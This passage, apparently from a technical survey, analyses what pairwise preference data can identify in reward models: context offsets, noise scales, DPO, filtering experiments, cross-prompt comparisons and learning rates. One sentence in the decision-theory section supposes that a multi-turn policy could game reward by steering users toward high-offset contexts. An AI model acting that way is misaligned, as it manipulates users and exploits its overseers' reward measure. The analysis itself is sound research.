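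In a pooled model, identification depends on the features rather than the comparison graph. For the linear form u(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), each comparison reveals the value of w · d, where d = φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2) is the difference between the responses' features. The weights w are identified if and only if these difference vectors span the m-dimensional parameter space. If they do not, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to all of them, so w and w + v give the same probabilities for every comparison in the data.

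Suppose clinicians have only compared answer A, which is short and technical, with answer B, which is long and plain. The model has one weight for technical answers to clinicians and another for short ones. A beats B 73.1% of the time, so the two weights add up to 1, but they could be 1 and 0, or 3 and −2. The model cannot predict how answer D, which is short and plain, would do against B, because that depends on the second weight alone. Comparing A with D would determine the first weight and therefore the second, while more comparisons between A and B would only refine the estimate of their sum.

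Once the differences span the space, a pooled model assigns a definite utility to every response, including its level. This does not contradict the offset proof, because the analyst chose an offset for each context by leaving out features that depend on the context alone. Comparisons within contexts cannot test that choice. A neural reward model also returns some level for every prompt, which depends on the model's architecture and training as well as the data.

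### Uses that survive the ambiguities

Whether this matters depends on what the utility is for. It doesn't affect ranking the responses to a single prompt, or generating several responses and keeping the best. An offset shifts the utilities of all the responses by the same amount, and a change of scale alters the gaps between them but not their order.

Developers also use rewards to train language models, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. For each prompt, the training objective is the expected utility minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best policy, meaning the best set of response probabilities:

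π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) · exp(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. An offset multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), so it cancels.

Their training method uses this fact. Solving the equation for the utility gives

u(x, y) = β log(π*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is infeasible to compute for a language model because it sums over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every Bradley-Terry probability. Rafailov and colleagues can therefore fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The logarithm of the probability ratio serves as an implicit reward, with its own convention for setting the offset.

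The noise scale affects the optimal policy. If the fitted utility is u(x, y)/s(x), the policy is the one that the true utility would give with a penalty of β · s(x). Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, their true utility gap is 2, and β = 1. The trained model should choose the better response 88.1% of the time if the noise scale is 1, but only 73.1% if it is 2, because the fitted gap shrinks to 1. Training therefore has less effect on prompts with noisier judgments. A developer may welcome that caution, but the comparisons do not show whether people cared less about those prompts.

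Choosing one response for several possible contexts means averaging utility differences. Suppose the person asking the medical question is equally likely to be a clinician or a lay adult. A leads B by 1 for clinicians and trails by 2 for lay adults, so its average lead is −0.5 and B is the better choice. Offsets do not affect this average. But if the noise scale is 3 for clinicians and 1 for lay adults, the true gap for clinicians is 3, so A's average lead is +0.5 and A is the better choice. Averaging requires a common scale across contexts, which the votes do not determine.

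| Use of the fitted utility | Changed by context offsets? | Changed by unequal noise scales? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | No | No |
| Optimum of KL-regularised training | No | Yes |
| Averaging utility differences over contexts | No | Yes |
| A fixed score threshold for refusing | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing responses to different prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering a dataset that covers many prompts | Yes | Yes |

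A chatbot might use a threshold, sending its best answer if the score is above 0.5 and otherwise declining to help. With the scores in the medical table, it always answers. Subtracting 3 from every score in the emergency row changes no preference, but it lowers the best score there from 2 to −1, so the chatbot refuses to tell someone in an emergency to seek care.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer, which converts scores into probabilities, before using the scores to route queries or block unsafe responses. To fit this layer, developers need different labels, such as whether each response was acceptable. A single increasing function from score to probability is not enough because it preserves the order of all scores, so a response that ranks too high because of its prompt's offset will still do so.

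Researchers have measured the effect of offsets most directly in filtering. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the best 30% of about 1,500 responses to 378 prompts, and judged the selection by human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The six main reward models selected responses with average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then generated twelve other responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score from the scores of that prompt's candidates. This changes only the offset, so every ranking within a prompt stayed the same, but between 23% and 50% of the selected responses changed. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

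They also calculated how much better each selection could have been. Taking the right number of responses from each prompt, without changing the rankings within prompts, would have added 0.36 to 0.48 points to the original selections. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055. For this task, the level of a prompt's scores mattered far more than the order of its responses, although the order is what pairwise training data reveal.

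Removing the offsets did harm, which is surprising because three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and these do not constrain offsets. Two of those three were harmed the most, so their offsets must have carried some information about quality. This is probably because a network applies the same features to every prompt. If it has learned from thousands of comparisons that accurate answers win, it may give low scores to all four answers to a prompt when all four are inaccurate. This generalisation is useful, but it comes from the network's structure, and another network could fit the same comparisons equally well with worse offsets.

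### Comparing responses to different prompts

The most direct way to learn the offsets is to ask people to compare responses to different prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of preferring y1 in context x1 to y2 in context x2 are u(x1, y1) − u(x2, y2). Adding an offset c(x) to the utilities in each context changes this difference by c(x1) − c(x2), so these comparisons identify how the offsets differ. If enough comparisons link the prompts, only one constant for the entire dataset remains unknown.

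Sun and colleagues recommend these comparisons for a different reason. They treat each combination of prompt and response as a player, and point out that the statistical theory does not require both players to share a prompt. They argue that comparisons across prompts yield more accurate labels. In their model, an annotator is more likely to pick the response with the higher utility when the gap in utility is larger, and gaps tend to be larger across prompts because the prompts' average utilities also differ.

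Sun and colleagues work out an example with normally distributed utilities. When the utilities of responses to one prompt have a variance of 1, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula with noise scale 1, about 67.5% of the labels agree with the true order. If the prompts' averages are also normally distributed, with a variance of 3, the total variance across prompts is 4, and comparing responses to different prompts would raise accuracy to 77.8%. They prove that, for a wide range of symmetric, single-peaked distributions, average accuracy is never lower across prompts than within a single prompt.

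More accurate labels are not necessarily more informative. An annotator who prefers an excellent answer to one question over a terrible answer to another will almost always be right, but the judgment adds little to what a rough model would already predict. Sun and colleagues' theory of neural reward models favours comparisons between responses of similar utility, because estimates of large utility gaps are unstable.

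In their experiments, comparisons across prompts nevertheless worked better. They generated two responses to each training prompt with six language models, and formed 40,000 pairs either within prompts or at random across them. An existing reward model, with added noise, supplied the labels. They then trained new reward models on each set and used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. The models trained on comparisons across prompts made better choices, as scored by the reward model that had supplied the labels.

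A follow-up tested whether the variety of responses explained the gain. When the two responses to each prompt were the middle two of ten, the reward model often learned almost nothing useful from comparisons within prompts, and comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When they were the best and worst of ten, the advantage of comparing across prompts mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had gaps nearly as small as the middle two, which suggests that ordinary preference data could also benefit from comparisons across prompts.

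These comparisons involved no people, so they leave the main objection unanswered. A reward model scores every response to every prompt, which means any two responses can be compared by score. But if a person is asked whether a correct answer to an arithmetic question is better than a decent poem about autumn, it is unclear what they should judge. They could consider how well each response does its job, how hard the job was, or how much it helps the person who asked. Each criterion implies different offsets. Advice that gets someone to hospital in time is worth far more than a convenient summary for a clinician if we judge by benefit to the reader, but it may be no better if we judge by how well each does its job.

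An annotation guide could specify one criterion, and the offsets would then measure that criterion. Without a guide, annotators may each use their own. The experiments also do not test the offsets, because choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt does not depend on them. If the reward model that supplied the labels was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its labels for comparisons across prompts would reflect its own unconstrained offsets.

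### Votes and ratings with a fixed reference point

Absolute judgments avoid the need to compare two prompts directly. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote that both answers are bad. Frick and colleagues use these votes in what they call the grounded Rao-Kupper model, an extension of a 1967 model for ties by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper. They imagine a fictitious "bad" language model whose coefficient is fixed at zero for every prompt. Let a and b be the exponentials of the coefficients of the two real models, A and B, and let λ ≥ 1 govern how often voters declare a tie. For a given prompt,

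P(A wins) = a / (a + λb + 1),

P(B wins) = b / (b + λa + 1),

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + a + b),

and an ordinary tie takes the remaining probability. The 1 in each denominator is the strength of the fictitious model. Because that strength stays fixed, adding an offset to both coefficients is no longer harmless. If both are 0, voters call both answers bad a third of the time. If both are 2, the share falls to 6.3%, and if both are −2 it rises to 78.7%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split between A and B in all three cases.

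Frick and colleagues conclude that the coefficients now reflect absolute quality, but this is true only if voters apply the same standard to every prompt. If voters forgive a clumsy proof of a hard theorem but call a slightly dull birthday message bad, the coefficients measure quality relative to a standard that changes with the prompt.

Numerical ratings fix the offset in a similar way, and the training loss shows how. Suppose a prompt has n rated responses, and e_j is the model's score for response j minus its rating. With ē as the average of these errors, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

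(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē².

Adding an offset shifts all the errors equally, so it changes only the second part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to train three versions of a reward model on ratings of four responses to each of 5,239 prompts. One version used the full loss, another dropped the second part, and the third kept the second part but replaced each prompt's average rating with another prompt's.

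The larger of the two networks, with 1.7 billion parameters, was tested on 1,123 new prompts. Responses selected by the full version were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected without the second part, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the version with the wrong averages. The network without the second part was slightly better at ranking responses within prompts, at 76.1% accuracy against 75.3%, so a developer using the usual accuracy test would choose the network that is worse at filtering.

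Success in this experiment means predicting people's ratings, and raters may also adjust their standards to the prompt. About a quarter of the variation in ratings lies between prompts in HelpSteer, the dataset used here, but the share is close to zero in its successor, HelpSteer2. An offset learned from ratings depends on how the raters used the scale.

Fang and colleagues show that two coarse labels per response can determine both the level and the noise. One label records whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold τ1, and the other records whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ2.

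1. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds. Convert them to positions on the normal curve, z1 = Φ⁻¹(q1) and z2 = Φ⁻¹(q2).
2. The standard deviation is s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2).
3. The mean is r = τ1 + s · z1.

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that exceeds them 84.1% and 50% of the time, respectively, has positions 1 and 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. A response that exceeds them 69.1% and 50% of the time has positions 0.5 and 0, so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would determine only the ratio (r − τ)/s, which again confounds quality with noise.

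Preference datasets seldom include such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them from the scores of either a reward model or a language model acting as a judge, placing the thresholds at fixed quantiles. Models trained with these labels on MultiPref, a dataset in which several annotators judged each comparison, reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on the RewardBench test, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a second test, PPE-P, the version with labels from a Skywork reward model did worse than the ordinary model, scoring 56.3% against 59.3%.

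These tests compare responses within prompts, so they can't confirm that the levels are right. The improvement may also come from the labeling models' knowledge, which the ordinary Bradley-Terry model never received. The filtering experiments are also somewhat circular, since their two Skywork models had learned from pairwise preferences. The proof shows that two labels are enough if the thresholds mean the same thing in every context, but labels from a model with arbitrary offsets will carry those offsets.

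### The same problem in decision theory

Decision theorists ran into a similar problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a person chooses between acts whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. Savage showed that if the choices satisfy certain axioms, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility, with a probability for each state. One axiom requires the person to rank outcomes the same way in every state. Reading the probabilities as beliefs also requires each outcome to have the same utility in every state.

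Robert Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather win $100 if she lives than $100 if she dies, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who assumed that money was equally valuable in both cases would wrongly conclude that he expects her to live.

If utility depends on the state s, the value of an act f is Σ p(s) · u(s, f(s)). Now replace the probabilities p(s) with any other positive probabilities q(s), and the utility with

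v(s, f(s)) = (p(s)/q(s)) · u(s, f(s)) + c(s).

The new expected utility equals the old one plus Σ q(s) · c(s). This sum is the same for every act, so the choices don't change. The term c(s) is a context offset. The man's bets can't show how terrible his wife's death would be for him, because he would suffer that loss whichever bet he had made. The multiplier p(s)/q(s) corresponds to the noise scale. Choices between bets reveal a state's probability times a utility difference, whereas votes on responses reveal a utility difference divided by the noise scale.

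The proposed remedies are similar too. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler suggested asking people to rank hypothetical lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, such as being a widower with $100 or a husband with nothing. These are comparisons across contexts, and they draw the same objection, that nobody faces such a choice. Jacques Drèze instead considered situations in which people can influence which state occurs. For example, a husband who pays for a better surgeon reveals something about how much he values his wife's survival itself.

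Drèze's case also shows a limit on the safe uses of a reward model. Offsets cancel from the optimum of KL-regularised training because the language model cannot affect which prompts it receives. In a conversation with several turns, each response influences what the user writes next, and so the next context. If the developer trains for total reward over the conversation, a policy can gain reward by steering users towards contexts with high offsets, and comparisons within contexts do not constrain those offsets.

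## Learning when almost every context is new

An analyst can work out the utility differences in a context from that context's votes alone, given enough votes on the right pairs. Language model datasets almost never have enough votes per context, because most prompts occur only once.

Suppose n comparisons fall at random on M equally likely contexts. They form about n²/2 pairs of comparisons, and two comparisons share a context with probability 1/M. The expected number of matching pairs is therefore about

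n² / 2M.

With 100,000 comparisons and a trillion contexts, the expected number of matches is 0.005, so there is a 99.5% chance that no context occurs twice. A developer would need about 1.4 million comparisons to expect one match. A trillion is a modest number of contexts, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a trillion four-word sequences.

Some prompts are more common than others, and the popular ones recur. If 1% of users type the same greeting, 100,000 comparisons include about 1,000 with that greeting, which form about half a million pairs of comparisons with the same prompt. These pairs provide a lot of information about the greeting but none about other prompts. Even for the greeting, the same two responses may never be compared again, because a language model usually writes new responses each time.

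### Many votes on a few items, or one vote on each of many

Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. On Chatbot Arena, the items are language models, and with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, each model appears in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, the items are responses, and there are typically half as many comparisons as items.

Estimating N separate utilities from randomly chosen pairs requires on the order of N log N comparisons, and Fang and colleagues report that maximum likelihood succeeds with about that many. Ignoring constant factors, 130 language models require about 600 comparisons, and Chatbot Arena has thousands of times more. A reward dataset with 200,000 responses would require about 2.4 million comparisons but has only 100,000. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't close the gap, because every new comparison adds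 two new responses.

### What a single vote per context can estimate

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general difficulty in 1948. Some parameters, which they called structural, affect all the observations. Others, called incidental, affect only a few observations each, and their number grows with the data. Maximum likelihood can then give wrong estimates of even the structural parameters, however much data there is.

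For example, suppose each prompt has two responses, and each response independently gets a thumbs-up with probability σ(c(x) + w · φ(x, y)). The weights w are structural parameters, and each prompt's offset c(x) is an incidental parameter. Estimating all of these parameters together by maximum likelihood creates the following problem.

1. If both responses to a prompt get the same mark, the estimated offset goes to plus or minus infinity and the prompt has no influence on w.
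2. If only one gets a thumbs-up, the likelihood is highest when the offset places the two responses symmetrically around zero. Each mark then has probability σ(w · z/2), where z is the features of the response with the thumbs-up minus those of the other.
3. The weights enter the likelihood only as w/2, so the estimate of w approaches twice the true value as the number of prompts grows.

A true utility gap of 1 would therefore appear as a gap of 2, and a 73.1% preference as one of 88.1%. The remedy, which economists call conditional logit, is to keep only the prompts where exactly one response got a thumbs-up. Among these prompts, the probability that y1 got it rather than y2 is σ(w · (φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2))). The offset cancels, leaving the conditional Bradley-Terry formula. A pairwise comparison always meets this condition, because the annotator has to pick exactly one response. Shared weights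 can therefore be estimated consistently from prompts with one comparison each, even though every prompt has its own unknown offset.

Nothing similar removes a utility difference specific to one context. If the difference between two responses is unrelated to differences in other contexts, one vote is the only evidence about it, and its maximum likelihood estimate is infinite in the winner's favor.

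Some averages over contexts can still be estimated. If y1 wins with probability p, any score assigned to a single vote has an expected value that is linear in p. The plain average of the votes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average win probability, with no model needed. The utility gap is the log-odds of p, which is not linear, so no way of scoring single votes gives an unbiased estimate of the mean utility gap. This means a leaderboard of average coefficients requires pooling across contexts, although a leaderboard of average win rates does not. Predicting the preference for a particular prompt also requires pooling, which is why Prompt-to-Leaderboard shares one network across all prompts.

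### How fast pooled estimates improve

The simplest pooled utility is linear, u(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), with m known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate ŵ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (1/n) Σ_k ((ŵ − w) · z_k)² ) ≤ C √( (m + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where z_k is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison k. The left side is the typical error in the utility difference of a compared pair. The number of contexts doesn't appear on the right, so a million different prompts are no harder than ten if the same features describe them all. With 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.02 for 50 features and 0.22 for 5,000, leaving out the δ term.

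The bound applies to pairs like those in the data. Suppose one feature is "urgent question, short answer", and the two responses differ on it in 1% of comparisons. Only those comparisons carry information about its weight, so the error in that weight is about ten times as large as it would be if the responses differed on it in every comparison.

Thin coverage is especially harmful when a developer picks the response with the highest fitted utility. A poor response that won its only comparison can get a very high estimate, however much data the other responses have. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which this rule loses at least 0.1 in expected utility at every sample size. In the same setting, a pessimistic rule, which marks down responses that the data cover thinly, has a loss that shrinks in proportion to √(m/n).

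The constant C also grows exponentially with the largest utility difference the analyst allows. The information a vote carries about a difference Δ is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is 0.25 for equally good responses, 0.0066 at a difference of 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Measuring a difference near 10 as precisely as one near 0 therefore takes about 5,500 times as many votes. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that one response to a prompt often beats another almost every time, so the largest difference is large and the usual bounds are useless. The paper presents an algorithm that avoids the exponential factor by choosing what to compare.

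For a fixed dataset, the exponential factor describes a worst case in which the votes are as uninformative as possible. It also matters less to a developer who only wants the better response. Gaps of 8 and 10 correspond to win rates of 99.97% and 99.995%, and that developer doesn't need to distinguish them.

A linear utility may be wrong, so statisticians also study learning when the analyst assumes only that utility is a smooth function of d numbers describing the context and response. A parameter β measures the smoothness. With β = 1, utility changes at most in proportion to the distance between two descriptions, and larger values of β also limit how fast its slopes change. When β is 1 or less, a rough argument gives the rate of learning.

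1. Cut the space of descriptions into cells of width h. There are about h⁻ᵈ cells, and each contains about n·hᵈ comparisons.
2. Averaging within a cell leaves a squared sampling error of about 1/(n·hᵈ).
3. Treating utility as constant within a cell adds a squared error of about h^(2β).
4. Narrower cells reduce the error in step 3 but increase the sampling error. The two balance when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives a total squared error of about n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

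For smoother functions, fitting a polynomial in each cell gives the same formula. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can beat this rate for all functions of a given smoothness.

| Assumption about utility | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in m features | m/n | 2 times as much |
| Smooth, β = 1, d = 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Smooth, β = 1, d = 20 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as much |
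| Smooth, β = 10, d = 20 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |

In 20 dimensions, even a large dataset leaves most cells empty, so a new prompt usually has no near neighbours to learn from. Much greater smoothness makes up for this, because comparisons from distant prompts then become informative.

Luo and colleagues' *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* proves that a neural network can reach the optimal rate in a model where each item has its own utility plus a shared smooth effect of its circumstances. The paper bounds the unsquared error by n^(−β/(2β+d)) plus the square root of the ratio of items to comparisons. The second term is 0.009 for the Chatbot Arena figures. For reward data with half as many comparisons as responses, it is 1.4 and does not shrink as the dataset grows at that ratio. Reward models therefore have to drop the separate utility for each response and keep only the shared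 function.

### When a small error is enough

A developer who uses a reward model only to choose the best response can tolerate errors that do not change which response scores highest. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, relate the model's squared error to the average utility lost by choosing its highest-scoring response. Without further assumptions, their bound on the loss is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. If people clearly prefer the best response in nearly every context, the exponent rises from 1/3 towards 1. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 limits the loss to at most 0.1 without this assumption, and to close to 0.001 when preferences are very clear.

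*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) also concludes that a utility with large gaps is easier to learn. This is compatible with the finding that votes on lopsided pairs carry little information, because the direction of a large gap is easy to get right even though its size is hard to measure precisely.

The 2025 bound on the squared error itself is weak. It shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+d)), with half the optimal exponent, so at β = 1 and d = 20 halving it takes about four million times as much data. The networks may do better than this upper bound. The proof also assumes a finite set of responses with plenty of comparisons among them, which fits a menu of recommendations better than free text.

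In a simulation with ten-dimensional contexts and two possible responses, Luo, Ge and colleagues trained networks on 16,384 comparisons. As they made more of the training pairs ambiguous, with win probabilities between 40% and 60%, the networks' choices on clean test data became steadily worse. Many network sizes worked about equally well, which is reassuring because nobody knows the true smoothness in advance.

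### A theorem for reward models and its assumptions

Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee that is closer to practice because it does not require any prompt or response to occur twice. The guarantee assumes the following:

- A known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers between 0 and 1, and the true utility is a function of those numbers alone.
- That function has smoothness β.
- Extreme preferences are rare. The share of comparisons in which either response has a win probability below t is at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1.
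- The network is deep and wide enough for the amount of data, but most of its weights are zero and none exceeds 1 in size.
- Training brings the network's loss close to the lowest loss that any such network could reach.

Under these conditions the error in the predicted choice probabilities goes to zero. The error measure is the expected logarithm of the true probability over the predicted one, with very large values capped. Apart from factors for the network's depth and the logarithm of n, it falls as

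n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)).

With α = 1, this is the optimal rate from the table. With α = 0, which places no limit on extreme preferences, halving the error at β = 1 and d = 20 takes about two million times as much data, compared with 2,048 times as much when α = 1. The utility differences also converge for most pairs, but their error bound is divided by p(1 − p), so it is larger when one response nearly always wins.

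The theorem shows that pooling can work in principle when no context repeats, but it doesn't establish whether real embeddings meet its conditions. Suppose an embedding gives the same numbers to the medical question whether a clinician or a lay adult asks it. Even if the prompt states who is asking, the embedding drops that fact, which becomes hidden context, and no amount of data will recover its effect.

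Dimension is just as serious a problem. Language models commonly represent text with thousands of numbers. At d = 2,000 and β = 1, halving the error would take 2¹⁰⁰¹ times as much data, a number with 302 digits. Reward models evidently do learn from a hundred thousand comparisons, so the reason must be something the theorem does not assume, such as a utility that depends on only a few directions in the embedding. The proof also concerns a sparse network on top of a fixed embedding, whereas developers often train a dense network and its representation together. The theorem bounds only the average error over comparisons like those in the training data, so it does not guarantee accuracy on a new kind of prompt.

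### Experiments with more and fewer labels

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) provides some evidence for a small number of useful directions. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input, on a few human comparisons. The probe then labels many other pairs, which are used to train the language model. On HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, labels from a probe trained on 500 comparisons worked about as well as 1,000 to 2,500 original labels when the final training used Direct Preference Optimization. Performance began to rise after about 100 comparisons. A hundred comparisons could not determine an arbitrary smooth function of thousands of variables, so the pretrained model's activations probably already contain most of what these preferences depend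 on. The gain is limited because the extra labels include the probe's mistakes.

Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model to simulate annotators and varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a simpler method that ignores the pairing. This method trains an ordinary classifier with every winner as a positive example and every loser as a negative one, then uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier chose better responses at every sample size and improved more consistently as labels were added. In a separate test with 40,000 labels of varying quality, the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators all followed one utility, so these tests provide little evidence about what happens when people's utilities differ.

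This seems to matter in larger datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a seed set gave almost no improvement, while curated pairs kept improving the reward model. The theoretical rates describe how fast random error shrinks when all votes follow the same utility function. If pairs from different sources follow different standards that the input doesn't record, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the mixture of standards.

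### More prompts or more labels per prompt

A developer with money for a fixed number of labels can ask about many prompts once or about fewer prompts several times. The simplest version of this choice concerns an average win rate. Suppose the win probability varies between contexts with variance τ², and the average variance of a vote within a context is v. With M contexts and r votes on each, the variance of the estimated average is

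(τ² + v/r) / M.

For a fixed total of M·r votes, the standard error is smallest at r = 1. Repeated votes in the same context reduce only the randomness of voting, while votes in new contexts also reduce the variation due to which contexts were drawn. Suppose the win probability is 90% in half the contexts and 50% in the other half, so that τ² = 0.04 and v = 0.17. A thousand contexts with one vote each give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Two hundred contexts with five votes each give 1.9 points, about the same as 570 contexts with one vote each.

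The same reasoning applies to fitting a pooled utility. If the features captured everything that affects preferences, a repeated vote would be as useful as a vote on a new prompt with the same features. When the features leave something out, repeated votes keep reflecting the peculiarities of the same few prompts.

The best number of votes per context can depend on what a new context costs. If it costs a times as much as a vote, the best number is √(a·v/τ²), or one if the formula gives less than one. In the example, this is two votes when a context costs as much as a vote, and between four and five when it costs five times as much, as it might if an expert has to write the prompt. For ordinary reward data, a is small because a language model can usually write two responses for much less than it costs to annotate the pair, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts at between $0.10 and $0.70.

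Experiments on document retrieval support the same conclusion. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) keeps the total number of labels marking passages as relevant to search queries fixed. One retriever learned from all the queries with one relevant passage each, and others from a half, a third or a quarter of the queries with two, three or four passages each. Retrievers trained with more passages per query tended to rank the first relevant result lower. The extra labels marked additional passages rather than giving second opinions on the same one, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repeated preference votes.

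Ranking several responses to one prompt lies between the two options. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, but they all come from one judgment. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for such data has the same form as before, with n counting rankings instead of pairs. They also show that, for large samples, fitting the ranking as a whole gives a more precise estimate than splitting it into pairs, the method OpenAI used when it trained InstructGPT.

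### Noise, disagreement and missing features

Single votes are efficient for training, but they aren't enough to check whether a reward model's predicted probability is right in each context. Suppose the model predicts that y1 has a 73.1% chance of winning in each of a thousand contexts, and y1 wins in 731 of them. Each annotator may waver, or annotators may firmly disagree with one another. Or everyone may agree in every context, with y1 better in 731 of them, and the model may lack the feature that distinguishes those contexts from the others.

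A second vote on the same pair distinguishes between these explanations, but it matters who casts that vote. The table gives the chance that the second vote agrees with the first.

| Explanation | Another annotator votes | The same annotator votes again |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator wavers | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Annotators firmly disagree | 60.7% | 100% |
| Contexts differ and everyone agrees | 100% | 100% |

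In most datasets with repeated labels, the labels come from different people. They can reveal a missing feature, but they cannot show whether individual annotators waver or disagree with one another. Asking the same person again can distinguish the two, provided that the person does not remember the earlier answer. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement between annotators as a sign of preference strength. This is reasonable if annotators waver, but if they firmly disagree, a 60–40 split may hide strong preferences on both sides.

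The same ambiguity limits what a test score can show. Write the vote as 1 if y1 wins and 0 otherwise, let p be the true win probability and f the model's prediction. The average squared error of the predictions splits into

average of (vote − f)² = average of (p − f)² + average of p(1 − p).

The last term is randomness that no model could predict. In the example, the total is 0.197. All of it could be randomness, if annotators waver and the model is perfect, or all of it could be the model's error, if everyone agrees in every context. Single votes can't distinguish these cases because they determine only the total. Two independent votes on the same pair can, because the product of their values averages p², the remaining quantity needed to estimate the model's own error.

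Comparing two models is easier because the unpredictable term is the same for both. The difference between their scores on single votes is therefore an unbiased estimate of how much closer one is to the true probabilities. A developer can keep choosing the better of two reward models without ever learning how far it is from those probabilities.

In 2021 Yonghoon Lee and Rina Foygel Barber established a general limit of this kind. A confidence interval for the probability of an outcome, given the input, can become arbitrarily narrow with more data and still be valid whatever the relationship between input and outcome, but only if the effective number of different inputs is smaller than about n², the square of the sample size. Near this threshold, the repeat calculation, n²/2M, begins to give many matches. For 100,000 comparisons, the threshold is ten billion inputs, where each input includes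 the prompt and both responses. Beyond that, any narrow interval for a single prompt depends on an assumption such as linearity or smoothness, which the same data cannot fully check.

### Testing the model within a context

Votes on a single pair of responses cannot test the Bradley-Terry formula, however many there are, because some utility difference reproduces any win probability strictly between 0 and 1. Testing the formula requires comparisons among at least three responses in the same context. This is partly why some argue that transitivity is an empty requirement when contexts never repeat.

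For a single list of N items with k votes on every pair, Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, measure the distance between the true table of win probabilities and the nearest table that satisfies the model. The smallest typical deviation that any test can reliably detect, whatever the deviation's form, is of the order of 1/√(Nk). For 100 items and 4 votes per pair, this is about 5 percentage points, up to a constant factor. More items help because they add many more pairs than utilities, so a few votes per pair are enough when N is large.

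A test this general needs more than one vote per pair. Suppose all items are equally good and every vote is a coin flip, which fits the model. Now suppose instead that one coin flip per pair decided in advance which item always wins. With one vote per pair, we can't distinguish these cases from the votes. With two, the votes on a pair always agree in the second case but disagree half the time in the first.

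Makur and Singh also show that a departure of order 1/√N can make the Bradley-Terry ranking differ from the Borda score ranking. With a fixed number of votes per pair, that is about the smallest departure their test can detect. A dataset that passes may therefore contain departures nearly large enough to change the ranking.

Their favourable result depends on having many items in one comparison table. A prompt with three responses has only three pairs and one condition to test, which is that the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C add up to the log-odds of A beating C. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 73.1% of the time each. Under Bradley-Terry, A should then beat C 88.1% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, a standard test at the 5% level would need about 340 votes on each pair to detect the difference four times out of five, or over a thousand votes on one prompt.

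A test can also spread its votes over many prompts. Suppose the same three language models answer every prompt, and each of the three pairs gets one independent vote per prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible circles of votes are equally likely on each prompt whatever the utilities, so they are also equally likely on average over any collection of prompts. In the example with 80%, the circles have probabilities of 10.7% and 5.8%, and about 520 prompts would usually be enough to reveal the difference.

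This test cannot detect departures that run in opposite directions on different prompts and cancel out. An unusually high share of circular triples could still reveal some of them, because under the model at most a quarter of the triples are circular. A failed test also does not identify the cause, because a mixture of annotators who each follow the Bradley-Terry formula can fail it.

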